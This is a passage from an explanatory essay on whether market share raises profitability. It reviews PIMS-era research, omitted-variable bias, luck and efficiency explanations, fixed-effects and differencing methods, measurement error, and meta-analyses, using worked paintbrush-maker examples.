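Competition can make the plan much less profitable even if customers are loyal. If two firms both know that a new customer is worth $107, each has a reason to offer a slightly better introductory deal than the other, until most of the $107 goes to the customer. The winning firm also has to charge enough later to earn its $40, without driving away new customers who can see what they will eventually pay.

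With a network effect, a company that takes the early loss is betting that most users will settle on one supplier. They are less likely to do so if they can easily use two services at once, or if the services are compatible. Email has a strong network effect, but every provider shares in it, because a customer of one can write to the customers of all the others. The network effect therefore doesn't put a provider with 2 per cent of the market at a disadvantage. An early lead also may not last. Myspace lost its lead to Facebook, which BCG attributes to Facebook improving its service faster.

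If network effects or switching costs explain the higher profit, a business should lose money while it builds its share and earn more later, from customers who stay even though equally good products cost less elsewhere. PIMS is probably poorly suited to testing for network effects, because most of its records come from manufacturers before 2000, and a manufactured product such as a paintbrush works just as well if nobody else owns one.

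### Share, size and concentration

Several of these benefits come from things that usually accompany share but are distinct from it. Economies of scale depend on a business's total output, and experience depends on its cumulative output. A supplier's discount may depend on the size of the order. A timber merchant who also sells to furniture makers cares how much wood the brush division buys but has little reason to care about its share of the brush market. High prices may come from market concentration. In a study that measures share but omits these quantities, their effects can easily look like effects of share.

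A firm's size and its market share do not always go together. A boat varnish firm with 40 per cent of a $15 million market sells $6 million a year, while a firm with 5 per cent of a $2 billion detergent market sells $100 million. The detergent firm is far more likely to have economies of scale, despite having one-eighth of the varnish firm's share. Bhattacharya and colleagues likewise attribute scale savings in most firms to size rather than share.

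Share and output can also change separately within one business. If a rival of the brush division closes and its customers stop buying brushes, the division's share rises even though it makes no more brushes. It may be able to raise its price more easily, but it gains no economies of scale. If the market doubles and the division keeps its 20 per cent, its output doubles and its unit cost should fall. A manager with a target for raising share would therefore meet it when the rival closes but miss it when the market doubles.

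## How could share and profit rise together if share did nothing?

A critic could accept every figure in the 1975 PIMS article and still deny that gaining share raises profit. The critic would have to assume that businesses differ in something, such as efficiency or product quality, that both raises profit directly and wins customers. This difference would also have to last for years, so that a business has time to build up a large share. If so, businesses with large shares will earn more on average, even if share has no effect on profit.

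The premises show only that share and profit could be correlated even if share had no effect on profit. Concluding that share does nothing also requires assuming that the common cause explains all of the correlation.

### Efficient firms grow

Demsetz's *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973) is the best-known version of the argument. Economists had observed that concentrated industries tend to be more profitable, and many inferred that the leading firms avoided competing on price. According to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a sympathetic account, Demsetz began to doubt this after hearing of a claim that General Motors was the only car company making money. If a lack of competition had kept car prices high, General Motors' smaller rivals should have profited too.

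Demsetz argued that in a competitive market a firm grows large because it has found a cheaper way to make its product, or a better product. Suppose most brush makers spend $9 on each brush and sell it for $10, and one of them learns to make the same brush for $7. It can charge $9.50, take customers from the others, and earn $2.50 a brush while they earn $1. A researcher who studies the market a few years later will find that the firm has a large share and a high return, but its low costs came first and produced both.

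He tested this by comparing the profits of large and small firms. Large firms earned more in concentrated industries than in others, but small firms did not. According to the Fraser Institute, Sam Peltzman found in 1977 that concentration was associated with higher prices, but much more strongly with lower average costs.

These results count against the idea that a few large firms raise prices for everyone. They are much weaker evidence on whether share raises profit. If large brush makers had low costs because of their size, they alone would earn more, and Demsetz found this same pattern. He counted economies of scale among the advantages that make firms grow. Gale and Branch reviewed research on the same question in *Concentration versus Market Share* (1982) and agreed that concentration mattered little, but concluded that share raises profit through economies of scale. Deciding between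 the two readings would require knowing whether the leaders already had low costs when they were small.

### Lucky firms grow too

In *Causes of Interfirm Profitability Differences*, Mancke (1974) argued that luck could make share and profit rise together even if firms were equally efficient. A firm can't be sure how a new product will do. If the product happens to do well, the firm earns a high return and has more money to expand, so it outgrows its rivals.

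Imagine eight identical brush makers, each with $1 million of capital. Every year each of them brings out a new brush, which has an even chance of succeeding. A firm earns 30 per cent on its capital if the brush succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it puts all its profit back into the business. Sales are proportional to capital. If successes occur exactly as often as the odds predict, the industry looks like this after three years:

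| Successful brushes | Number of firms | Average yearly return | Capital of each | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30% | $2.20m | 18.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | $1.69m | 13.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | $1.30m | 10.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | $1.00m | 8.2% |

The firms rank in the same order by share and by return. Yet every firm can expect to earn 15 per cent on its capital next year, whatever its share. If the smallest firm borrowed to double its size, its expected return would still be 15 per cent.

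A firm can also stay on top for a long time by luck. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a quantity that starts at zero and rises or falls at random each year. Over ten years, it is most likely to stay always above zero or always below it, and least likely to split the time evenly. If the quantity is one firm's lead over another, an observer would probably see the same firm ahead for a decade and look for a reason.

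The eight brush makers' market shares are correlated with their past returns but do not predict future ones, because the success of each new brush depends on chance. Luck alone therefore cannot explain a correlation that continues, unless the effects of good luck last, as they might if a successful brush came with a patent or gave its maker a good reputation. In 1981 Richard Rumelt and Robin Wensley examined this combination of chance and lasting advantage in the PIMS data.

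### Why don't rivals catch up?

Bradley Gale, who co-wrote the 1975 PIMS article, replied to Mancke in 1977 with Richard Caves and Michael Porter, and Mancke answered them in *Interfirm Profitability Differences* (1977). In *The Structure within Industries and Companies' Performance*, Porter (1979) objected to both Demsetz and Mancke. He argued that if some firms earn more because they are efficient, inefficient firms have every reason to copy them, and if a firm has a lucky product, others should bring out something similar. Something must be stopping them, or the differences in profit would disappear.

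Porter's answer was mobility barriers, obstacles that keep a firm out of the more profitable parts of its own industry. A company that makes unbranded soap for supermarkets already has a factory, but, much like a newcomer to the industry, it would need to spend heavily on advertising before it could compete with a national brand. The national brands can therefore keep earning more, whether they first got ahead through skill or luck.

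This is a good objection to a theory that relies on efficiency or luck alone, but it does not show that share raises profit, because the barrier itself can cause both. A famous brand helps a soap maker sell more and also protects its prices, so share and profit will go together even if share adds nothing. Porter suspected that researchers in earlier studies, including one by Gale, had credited share with the effect of barriers because they did not measure barriers.

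Skill may also be hard to copy without any barrier of this kind. Anterasian and Phillips (1988), in *Discontinuities, Value Delivery, and the Share-Return Association*, argued that a business leads because it is good at choosing, making and promoting what its customers want. When such skills belong to a whole organisation, a rival can't acquire them by hiring a few of its employees, and may not even know what to copy. Economists have shown in a theoretical model that differences in profit can last without economies of scale or market power if firms can't tell in advance how efficient they will be. Potential entrants stay away because they know they may turn out to be inefficient.

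On this view, share and profit both measure the same skill. Share reflects how attractive the offer is to customers, while profit also depends on how cheaply the business can provide it. Anterasian and Phillips claimed that projects that give customers superior value will inevitably be profitable, because businesses abandon the ones that aren't. That claim is too strong, because managers who care about share can keep an unprofitable product for years, and we can't assume that managers don't care about share.

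### When profit pays for growth

Profit can also raise share directly. Suppose two brush makers each have $5 million of capital and 20 per cent of the market. One has a cheap lease and earns 30 per cent on its capital, or $1.5 million. The other pays full rent and earns 10 per cent, or $500,000. The rent doesn't affect which brushes customers buy. But if each firm spends half its profit on salespeople the following year, and every $100,000 brings in one point of share, the first gains 7.5 points and the second 2.5. The more profitable firm now has five points more of the market, although the extra share did not make it more profitable.

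Reverse causation fits an independent firm better than a typical PIMS business, which is a division of a large corporation. A division doesn't have to fund its growth from its own profits, because head office can move money between divisions, as it would under the growth-share matrix. But head office may also trust a division with a good record and give it more to spend. Since the cost of growing reduces profit straight away, reverse causation predicts high profit before a gain in share, and perhaps lower profit during it.

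Anterasian and Phillips tested whether market share raised later profit. They used the US Federal Trade Commission's yearly figures from 1974 to 1977 for 1,046 businesses in 141 markets, and compared the results with those for 396 PIMS businesses. Share had no significant positive effect on later profit in either source. They did find some sign that profit helped businesses defend their share when technology, regulation or competition changed abruptly, perhaps because they could afford to adapt, but not in every type of business.

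The test detects quick effects better than slow ones, because a reputation or a cost advantage from experience might take more than four years to affect profit. Failing to find a significant effect also doesn't show that there is none. The abrupt changes hurt both share and profit, usually by a large amount. An outside event can thus lower both in a single business, so following one business through time does not remove every common cause.

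### What a regression finds when it leaves out quality

Simple algebra shows how much a missing cause can matter. Suppose a business's ROI depends on its share and the quality of its products:

ROI = a + b × share + c × quality + noise

Here a is a constant, and b is the share effect, meaning the points of ROI that one more point of share adds if quality stays the same. c is the points of ROI that one more unit of quality adds. The noise is everything else that affects ROI, which for now we assume is unrelated to share or quality.

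A researcher who has no figures for quality can only fit a line relating ROI to share. The slope of that line is the covariance of share and ROI, which measures how far they move together, divided by the variance of share, which measures how widely share is spread:

measured slope = Cov(share, ROI) ÷ Var(share)

Replacing ROI with the equation above turns the covariance into b × Var(share) + c × Cov(share, quality). Dividing by Var(share) gives

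measured slope = b + c × Cov(share, quality) ÷ Var(share)

The measured slope is the share effect plus a bias. The bias disappears only if quality doesn't affect ROI or is unrelated to share.

To put hypothetical numbers on this, measure quality on a scale where the average business scores 0 and the variance is 1. Let share depend on quality and on other influences:

share = 20 + 10 × quality + other influences

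where the other influences have nothing to do with quality and have a variance of 100. The variance of share is then 10² × 1 + 100 = 200, and its covariance with quality is 10. A business with ten points more share than another will, on average, have quality that is higher by 10 × 10 ÷ 200, or half a unit.

If share has no effect (b = 0) and a unit of quality adds ten points of ROI (c = 10), the measured slope is

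0 + 10 × 10 ÷ 200 = 0.5

Ten more points of share go with five more points of ROI, exactly as in PIMS, and all five come from the half unit of quality. If share has a small effect (b = 0.1) and a unit of quality adds eight points (c = 8), the slope is 0.1 + 8 × 10 ÷ 200, which is again 0.5. The researcher cannot tell these cases apart, but they have different consequences for a business that gains ten points of share:

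| | b = 0, c = 10 | b = 0.1, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured slope | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in ROI if quality stays the same | 0 points | 1 point |
| Change in ROI if quality rises by one unit | 10 points | 9 points |

The return on a gain in share therefore depends on how the business gained it. With b = 0.1, if the paintbrush division gains ten points of share because a rival closes, its ROI rises by one point. That is $50,000 a year on its $5 million of capital, compared with $250,000 at the PIMS average. If the division gains the same ten points by making a better brush, its ROI rises by nine points, or $450,000 a year. The PIMS figure of five points is halfway between one and nine because quality accounts for half the variance in share in this example. If the division gained the ten points by cutting its price, it would also earn less on each brush, and its ROI would probably fall.

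With 6,000 businesses instead of 600, the researcher would measure the slope of 0.5 more precisely but still know nothing about b. Adding quality to the regression would help, but PIMS based its quality figures partly on managers' opinions and had no figures for luck or managerial skill. *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* reports that omitting such factors exaggerated the apparent effects of strategy in the PIMS data.

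The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the missing factor is a tendency to discount, which raises share just as quality did but lowers ROI, so that c is −4. If the share effect is 0.7, the measured slope is 0.7 − 4 × 10 ÷ 200, which is again 0.5. The PIMS figure would then be too low. Most of the common causes critics have proposed, including efficiency, good management and luck, raise both share and profit, so they would make the figure too high. But we can't tell from the formula alone which kind of factor matters more.

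### Small businesses that prosper and leaders that don't

Critics of the emphasis on share also pointed to successful firms with small shares. Hamermesh, Anderson and Harris had written about such firms in *Strategies for Low Market Share Businesses* (1978). Porter noted that Crown Cork and Seal, a smaller can maker, persistently outperformed National Can, American Can and Continental Can.

PIMS also contained exceptions. *Strategies of effective low share businesses* (Woo and Cooper, 1981) compared successful low-share businesses with successful high-share businesses and unsuccessful low-share ones. The successful low-share businesses tended to be in stable markets rather than protected ones. *Evaluation of the strategies and performance of low ROI market share leaders* (Woo, 1983) studied 41 market leaders that performed poorly.

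Such cases show that a business can earn well without a large share, and that a large share doesn't guarantee a high return. They are weak evidence about the average effect of share, because one would expect many exceptions even if share caused the entire PIMS difference. Suppose each point of share really adds half a point of ROI, and other factors make returns vary around that average relationship with a standard deviation of 15 points. A business with 30 per cent of its market would then earn ten points more, on average, than one with 10 per cent. But in a random pair of such businesses, the one with the smaller share would have the higher return almost a third of the time, assuming returns are normally distributed.

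The exceptions also don't show what would happen if the same businesses changed their share. A specialist that earns 30 per cent with a small share might earn 35 per cent with a larger one, or 15 per cent if it had to sell to customers who don't value its speciality. An unprofitable leader might do even worse if it were smaller. Woo and Cooper's comparison of successful and unsuccessful small businesses can help identify what the successful ones do differently, but it can't isolate the effect of share because both groups had small shares.

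Whole industries in which small firms do better are harder to dismiss. Porter divided the firms in 38 American consumer goods industries into leaders, the largest firms that together made at least 30 per cent of their industry's sales, and followers. Between 1963 and 1965 the leaders earned an average of 11.7 per cent on shareholders' equity after tax and the followers 10.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In 15 of the industries, the followers earned at least half a point more than the leaders. Followers were well ahead in carpets, liquor and periodicals, for example, and leaders in soap, soft drinks and photographic equipment.

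Porter found that followers tended to do better than leaders where large firms had few economies of scale or where a small firm could specialise. Leaders did much better in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. This suggests that any benefit of share depends on the industry, although he lacked the figures to test whether the gap between leaders and followers in each industry was more than chance. The tax records he used also assigned each diversified company to a single industry, so some of his "leaders" may have been large only in other businesses.

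He thought the 15 industries were awkward for Demsetz, who would have to say that their largest firms were not efficient. But Demsetz had already written that some improvements work best in small firms, and that in those cases small firms should earn more. He considered it a question of fact which kind of improvement is more common. His answer is consistent, but it means that neither a positive nor a negative relationship between size and profit can be strong evidence for his theory.

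### Gaining share by improving the product

Share can still raise profit when a common cause raises both. Demsetz's efficient brush maker may have grown because its costs were low, and then paid less for bristles because it had grown. With b = 0.1 and c = 8, most of the PIMS difference comes from quality, but some still comes from share. Wernerfelt argued in *The Relation Between Market Share and Profitability* (1986) that gaining share can be a means to profit, though he accepted that nobody can give precise rules for gaining it in complex and changing markets.

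Quality may also be partly a result of share. Leaders in PIMS spent more of their revenue on research, which may be one reason their products were better. Suppose ten more points of share let the brush division pay for research that improves its brushes by a quarter of a unit. With the same values of b and c, its ROI eventually rises by one point directly and by 8 × 0.25, or two points, through better brushes. A researcher who treated quality purely as a common cause, and so compared only businesses of equal quality, would find only the one point and understate the effect of share.

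A defender of building share can also argue, more practically, that if better products raise both share and profit, a firm can get both by improving its products. Buzzell and Gale later gave similar advice in *The PIMS Principles*. In the example, a brush that is one unit better brings the division ten points of share and $450,000 a year. That figure allows for the running costs of making a better brush, which reduce ROI, but not for the cost of developing it. If development costs $900,000, the division recovers the money in two years.

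Only one of the nine points of ROI in that example comes from share, so the better brush would still be worth $400,000 a year if the division's share did not change. The advice also works only for causes that a firm can change. A firm can buy better bristles and, more slowly, train better managers, but it can't change its past luck.

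## What happened when researchers tried to remove the hidden causes?

PIMS had no figures for luck or managers' skill, but it had four years of records on each business. From the mid-1980s, researchers used these repeated records to remove the effects of hidden causes without measuring the causes themselves.

Some scholars already doubted the share effect on theoretical grounds. Christen and Gatignon (2004), in *PIMS and the market share effect*, recall an early objection by Rumelt and Wensley that the correlation had no theory behind it. Wensley added in 1982 that if every firm knew share was profitable, all of them would compete harder for it until the extra return disappeared, unless something limited the competition. This is a good reason to doubt that a firm can gain share cheaply once everyone wants it, but a business that gained its share before then could still profit from it.

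### Past returns as a stand-in

Jacobson and Aaker (1985), in *Is market share all that it's cracked up to be?*, used past ROI to stand in for the unobserved factors. A gifted manager or a cheap lease that raises a business's profit this year probably raised it last year too. Comparing businesses that earned the same last year should therefore remove much of the hidden difference between them. In its simplest form, such a regression is

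ROI this year = a + b × share + d × ROI last year + noise

where d is the part of last year's ROI that carries over.

In the PIMS data, Jacobson and Aaker found that a large part of the association between market share and ROI was spurious, because some third factor caused both. The direct effect of share was much smaller than earlier studies had indicated, though they did not conclude that it was zero. They concluded that managers paid too much attention to share and too little to other fundamentals.

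Past ROI is an imperfect stand-in for the hidden causes, and using it can make the estimate either too high or too low. Suppose two brush makers both earned 20 per cent last year, but one has a much larger share. The larger one is probably the better business and had an unlucky year. When its return recovers, the regression will attribute the effect of skill to market share.

The estimate can also be too low, because last year's ROI already includes any benefit of last year's share. Suppose each point of share adds half a point of ROI, and 80 per cent of a business's good or bad luck carries over from one year to the next. The regression in effect subtracts 80 per cent of last year's ROI from this year's. For a business with a steady share, this removes the luck carried over from last year, but also 80 per cent of the benefit of share. The estimate of b is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Dividing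 0.1 by (1 − 0.8) recovers the full effect, but only if luck is unrelated to share, and the critics argued that the two were related.

Jacobson continued this work alone. In a Spanish-language review, *Cuestiones pendientes en la metodología PIMS*, Mosqueda Almanza (2010) counts Jacobson's 1988 article among the works that treat a large share as a result of efficiency rather than a cause of profit. In *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* (1990), Jacobson suggested that corporate culture, access to scarce resources, management skill and luck might be the main causes of success. He concluded that their influence was pervasive enough to invalidate many findings of studies that had ignored them. This criticism applied to everything PIMS researchers had said about strategy, including their advice on quality and marketing.

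*Marketing Science* printed two responses in the same issue: Buzzell's (1990) *Commentary on “Unobservable Effects and Business Performance”* and a commentary by William Boulding of Duke University, subtitled "Do Fixed Effects Matter?". Jacobson replied to both.

Fixed effects matter if a large part of the difference in profit between businesses lasts for years. *How Much Does Industry Matter?* divided the variation in returns among businesses in the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Line of Business data into parts due to the industry, the year, the parent corporation and the business itself. Lasting differences between businesses were very large, while those between industries were small and the parent corporation hardly mattered. But a business's market share changes slowly, so part of the lasting difference between businesses could be an effect of share.

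### Fixed effects and differencing, step by step

A fixed effect is a separate constant for each business in a regression:

ROI = constant for this business + b × share + noise

The constant absorbs every influence on the business's ROI that stays the same throughout the period, including those nobody has thought of. The researcher then estimates b only from changes within each business.

Imagine two brush makers, one ordinary and one exceptionally well run, with no noise in their returns:

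| | Share, year 1 | ROI, year 1 | Share, year 2 | ROI, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maker | 20% | 20.0% | 24% | 20.4% |
| Well-run maker | 40% | 30.0% | 38% | 29.8% |

In the first year, the well-run maker has 20 points more market share than the ordinary maker and 10 points more ROI. That is half a point of ROI per point of share, the same ratio as in PIMS. But when the ordinary maker gains four points of share, its ROI rises by only 0.4 points, and when the well-run maker loses two points of share, its ROI falls by 0.2. Within each business, a point of share goes with a tenth of a point of ROI. The rest of each business's ROI is a constant, 18 points for the ordinary maker and 26 for the well-run one, so eight of the ten points between them in the first year are unrelated to share.

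Researchers can remove the constants by differencing, which means subtracting each business's figures for one year from its figures for the next. The constant is the same in both years, so it cancels:

change in ROI = b × change in share + change in noise

Researchers can also subtract each business's average over all years from its figure for each year. The ordinary maker's share averages 22 per cent and its ROI 20.2 per cent. In the first year, its share was two points below average and its ROI was 0.2 points below, so the slope is again 0.1. The two methods always give the same estimate with two years of data, but they can differ with four, because subtracting the average uses all the years at once.

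A researcher has to subtract the averages from share as well as ROI. Subtracting them only from ROI would give a slope of about 0.003 instead of 0.1 for the two brush makers, because it would compare small movements in ROI with the large difference in share between the businesses. *Common Errors*, an article on methods in finance research, shows that this shortcut gives wrong estimates however large the sample, and recommends fixed effects instead.

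### What it costs to use only the changes

Fixed effects don't remove anything that changes during the period. If the ordinary maker gained its four points because it hired a better designer in the second year, the designer may also have raised its ROI, in which case the estimate of b will be too high. If it gained them by cutting its price, the estimate will probably be too low. Most changes in share have causes like these.

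Using only changes also leaves much less variation to learn from. Suppose the true shares of a large group of businesses have a variance of 200 and a correlation of 0.95 from one year to the next. The variance of the yearly change is then

2 × 200 × (1 − 0.95) = 20

which is a tenth of the variance in the shares themselves. With the same amount of noise in ROI, the margin of error around b is about three times as wide. Differencing usually makes the noise worse too, because the change in ROI contains the noise of both years.

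Errors in the reported shares cause a different problem. A business knows its own sales but has to estimate the size of its served market, so its reported share may easily be off by a couple of points. Suppose these errors have a variance of 5 and are independent from year to year. The regression then measures

true effect × real variation ÷ (real variation + error)

| | Shares themselves | Yearly changes |
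|---|---|---|
| Real variation | 200 | 20 |
| Measurement error | 5 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Proportion that is real | 200 ÷ 205 = 98% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
| Measured slope if the true effect is 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Measurement errors account for a third of the variation in recorded yearly changes in market share, and ROI doesn't respond to these errors. The regression therefore understates the true effect by a third, although the same errors hardly matter when the researcher compares businesses in a single year. Adding more businesses would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true value of 0.3.

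A longer gap between the two years reduces the share of the measured change that is error. PIMS has four years of figures, so a researcher could compare the first year with the fourth. If the correlation over three years is 0.95³, or about 0.86, the real variation in the change is 57 and the error is still 10, so about 85 per cent of the measured change is real. But the business may also change its managers, products or prices in those three years.

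Measurement error alone seems unlikely to explain the critics' results. For a true effect of 0.5 to appear as 0.1, four-fifths of the variation in yearly changes in share would have to be error. In this example, the errors in each year's share would need a variance of 40, so businesses would typically misjudge their shares by more than six points, with a new error every year. That seems too large for businesses with an average share of around 20 per cent. Smaller errors could still account for a good part of the results if the benefit of share also takes several years to arrive, because yearly changes would miss most of that benefit.

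Errors in ROI that are unrelated to share widen the margin of error but leave the estimate right on average. Hamermesh, in *Why Do Fixed-Effects Models Perform So Poorly?*, argued that this kind of error was one reason studies of changes over time often gave imprecise results. He used economists' salaries from administrative records, which had no measurement error, and got precise estimates from changes alone. A division's yearly profit is harder to measure than a salary, because accountants have to divide shared costs among divisions and decide which year an expense belongs to.

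### Does the effect depend on the market?

Boulding worked with Richard Staelin, also at Duke, on a model that let the benefit of share differ between markets. Boulding and Staelin (1990), in *Environment, Market Share, and Market Power*, divided profit into average price and average cost and gave each its own equation. Price and cost could depend on the business's share in the previous year, the change in its share since then, and conditions in its market. The model also included interactions, which allow the effect of share to vary with those conditions. In simplified form, the part of the price equation that concerns last year's share is

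price = a + (b + c × market conditions) × last year's share + other terms

If c is not zero, the effect of share on price varies. For example, a brush maker with a large share might get a higher price where newcomers can't easily enter, but not where they can.

Treating last year's share separately from the recent change in share distinguishes the benefit of a strong position from the cost of gaining share, for example by cutting prices. Separate equations for price and cost also help distinguish economies of scale from power over customers, but not from power over suppliers, which also lowers costs.

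In *A Look on the Cost Side*, Boulding and Staelin (1993) estimated three average cost equations. They divided the unobserved factors into ones that stay fixed, ones that are random, and ones that fade gradually. For a brush maker, these might be a factory near the port, a burst pipe, and a good supplier relationship that weakens over the years. Differencing, which subtracts last year's figures from this year's, removes the effect of the location but not of a factor that fades. If 80 per cent of such a factor carries over each year, the researcher has to subtract 80 per cent of last year's figures to leave only what is new in that factor.

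This approach fits the 1975 finding that leaders had a much larger advantage in some markets than in others. It also makes estimation harder, because researchers must estimate how share affects costs under each set of conditions from yearly changes that are already small and partly error.

### Controlling for a part of profit

Another dispute concerned arithmetic. ROI consists of accounting figures:

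ROI = (sales − purchases − other costs) ÷ capital

If a regression of ROI on share also controls for one of these figures, the coefficient on share leaves out any effect that share has through that figure.

Suppose purchases make up $4 million of the paintbrush division's $9 million of costs, and ten more points of share would get it a 5 per cent discount from suppliers. The discount would save $200,000 a year, or four points of ROI on the division's $5 million of capital. If the extra share also saved $50,000 a year on advertising, that would add one point, for a full effect of five points. A researcher who controls for purchases compares businesses with the same purchases, so the estimate leaves out the discount and comes to one point. That correctly measures the effect of share apart from purchases, but the division's owner wants to know the full effect.

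Farris, Parry and Ailawadi showed in 1992 that Jacobson and Aaker's 1985 model was biased because some of its explanatory factors were also components of ROI. They concluded that this explained its low estimate of the share effect. In their reply, *Composite Dependent Variables and the Market Share Effect* (1993), Jacobson and Aaker accepted that their model was subject to the bias, but argued that their critics had replicated it incorrectly, because the separate equations for the components of ROI did not follow from the original model. They then examined versions without the bias to see how much it had mattered, and suggested a way to study the components while still controlling for unobserved factors.

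Their concession means that the 1985 estimate can't be taken as the whole effect of market share, but the hidden causes may still have mattered. A model that omits management skill counts the effect of skill as part of the effect of share, while controlling for purchases excludes any gain that share brings by making purchases cheaper. A low estimate could therefore come from correcting the first mistake or from making the second, and the 1985 model may have done both.

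In *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship* (1989), Farris, Parry and Webster had warned against mixing accounting components with causes such as relative price. They also objected to regressions that left out one of the components or added effects that should be multiplied. For example, an extra point of return on sales adds two points of ROI for a business that makes $2 of sales per dollar of capital, and three points for one that makes $3. An ordinary linear regression estimates the same effect for both.

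The choice of controls matters so much because purchases were the largest item in their breakdown of 2,124 PIMS businesses. Controlling for purchases therefore removes the largest part of what the regression was meant to explain.

Ailawadi, Farris and Parry used the same kind of breakdown in 1999 to look for clues about the hidden causes. According to Mosqueda Almanza, they estimated a share coefficient of 0.537, with a margin of error of 0.025, which is close to the half point found in 1975. They concluded that lower purchasing costs were a key link between share and ROI, whichever way the causation ran. The hidden factor therefore probably lowers purchases relative to sales. Luck that only filled a half-empty factory would be a poor candidate, because it would mainly raise sales per dollar of capital. Skilful buying and a better product that sells at a higher price are common causes that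 would lower the purchases ratio, but bargaining power from a large share would lower it too, and that is a share effect.

### Does a large share come before high profit?

In *Discontinuities, Value Delivery, and the Share-Return Association*, Anterasian and Phillips tested whether market share had a positive effect on later profit, as it should if share causes profit. They modeled consumer durables, other consumer goods and capital goods separately in both the FTC and the PIMS data, and found no significant positive effect in any of the six samples.

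The FTC sample is valuable because most of the evidence on both sides had come from PIMS. Anterasian and Phillips pointed out that the two sources gave consistent results even though they were extremely different. If the results had disagreed, the reason might have been how PIMS respondents defined their markets or what kind of company joined the project.

How much six such results prove depends on how easily each test could have detected an effect. Splitting the 396 PIMS businesses three ways left an average of only 132 per model. If the six tests were independent and each had an even chance of detecting a real effect, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. If each had only a one in five chance, all six would miss it about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large, quick effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

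Other researchers had used data from the same FTC programme and reached a different conclusion. Christen and Gatignon report that Scherer and colleagues called the share effect "robust" in 1987, after studies of the FTC data, such as one by Ravenscraft in 1983, had supported the PIMS finding. Both results can be correct, because businesses with large shares can earn more than others in the same year even if a larger share doesn't lead to higher profit in the next. Anterasian and Phillips similarly wrote that share might be a good indicator of current profit but was less likely to be a good indicator of future profit.

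### Biased evidence or fuzzy evidence

By 2004 researchers had two main kinds of estimate. Those that compared different businesses were precise, but hidden causes might have biased them. Those that followed changes within each business removed the effects of lasting hidden causes, but they were imprecise, and too low when the reported shares contained errors. Christen and Gatignon's subtitle describes this as a choice between "biased evidence" and "fuzzy evidence". They warned that the available data are not always good enough for the more sophisticated methods.

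They tested the methods on data they had simulated with a known relationship between share and profit. Farris and Moore, who edited the volume, write that the simulation showed that differencing underestimates this relationship. This supports the argument about measurement error above, and it means a low estimate from differencing isn't enough to show that share has little effect. The simulation can't show how large the effect is in the real PIMS data, because the size of the underestimate depends on how much error those data contain and how slowly share changes.

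Mosqueda Almanza reports that Christen and Gatignon also compared three methods on 3,898 PIMS businesses: a simple regression, a fixed-effects model and a random-effects model. The random-effects model treats each business's constant as a random draw, so it uses differences between businesses as well as changes within them. It gave the largest estimate, though its results were not significantly better than those of the simple regression. Mosqueda Almanza puts that estimate at 0.57 for the whole sample, up from 0.30, which is presumably the fixed-effects figure.

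The standard random-effects model assumes that the hidden constants are unrelated to market share. Jacobson argued that they are related, because good managers both win customers and earn high profits. If he was right, a random-effects estimate has much of the same bias as a simple regression, so the agreement between the two adds little support for a large share effect.

A biased method is still defensible if its estimates are usually closer to the truth. Statisticians measure this with the mean squared error, the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimate. Suppose the true effect is 0.3. A method that gives 0.4 on average, with a standard error of 0.02, has a mean squared error of 0.1² + 0.02², or 0.0104. A method that gives 0.3 on average, with a standard error of 0.15, has a mean squared error of 0.0225, so the biased method is better. But if the biased method gave 0.6 on average,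 its mean squared error would be 0.0904, about four times that of the unbiased one. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know roughly how large the bias is, and researchers disagreed about its size in the PIMS data.

Of two studies with richer models, one found that share still mattered after controlling for hidden factors, and the other found that the disappearance of its effect elsewhere might be misleading. Annacker and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Unobservable effects in structural models of business performance*, used a system of equations in which quality could affect profit directly and indirectly, and added hidden factors one step at a time. After they controlled for the persistent factors, quality and share both still had statistically significant effects on profitability. This is evidence against the view that lasting skill or culture explains the whole correlation. It doesn't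 rule out hidden causes that change over time, and a statistically significant effect can still be small.

Hildebrandt and Temme (2004), in *The model by Phillips, Chang, and Buzzell revisited*, returned to a 1983 PIMS study of quality, share and profit, using six years of data instead of the original's two points in time. They noted that only a few studies had made the strong PIMS relationships disappear by controlling for hidden factors, and argued that some of those results might be artefacts of the method.

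### What the two sides accepted, and what stayed open

The main participants agreed that businesses with large shares earn more on average at any given time. Even Anterasian and Phillips, who rejected the idea that share causes profit, expected the two to be correlated. Defenders of the share effect had come to accept that simply comparing businesses was not enough, and built models that controlled for hidden factors. Jacobson and Aaker accepted that their best-known estimate left out some of the ways share might affect profit.

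Researchers' estimates of the effect differed. The timing test found no significant benefit, while the random-effects model gave 0.57 points of ROI for each point of share. For the paintbrush division, ten more points of share could therefore be worth between nothing and $285,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of gaining them.

Better statistics could narrow this range only so far, because researchers can rarely tell from the data why a business's share changed. They would need events that affect profit only by changing share. The PIMS questionnaire asked whether any major competitor had recently left the market. A rival's exit can raise the share of good and bad businesses alike, but it probably also affects profit directly, by letting the remaining businesses charge more whatever their own share. The rival may also have left because the market was in decline, in which case the remaining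 businesses would gain share just as their profits fell.

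## How large is the relationship in pooled and recent studies?

By the late 1980s there were enough studies of profit for a meta-analysis, in which researchers put published estimates on a common scale and look for what the larger ones have in common. Capon, Farley and Hoenig (1990), in *Determinants of Financial Performance*, gathered 320 studies published between 1921 and 1987 and counted how often each possible influence on performance had a positive or a negative sign. Market share was positively associated with performance, while firm size had no consistent relationship with it. The count is good evidence that the correlation exists, but it does not measure how large it is. Because none of the studies was a controlled experiment, the count is also not good evidence that share causes profit.

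Szymanski, Bharadwaj and Varadarajan (1993), in *An Analysis of the Market Share-Profitability Relationship*, pooled 276 findings from 48 studies of market share. They concluded that share had a positive effect on profitability on average, but the estimates depended heavily on the method and the data. The relationship weakened most when the regression included intangible factors specific to each firm, or when the data came from outside PIMS. They warned that in either case the average relationship "could be artifactual", meaning not real.

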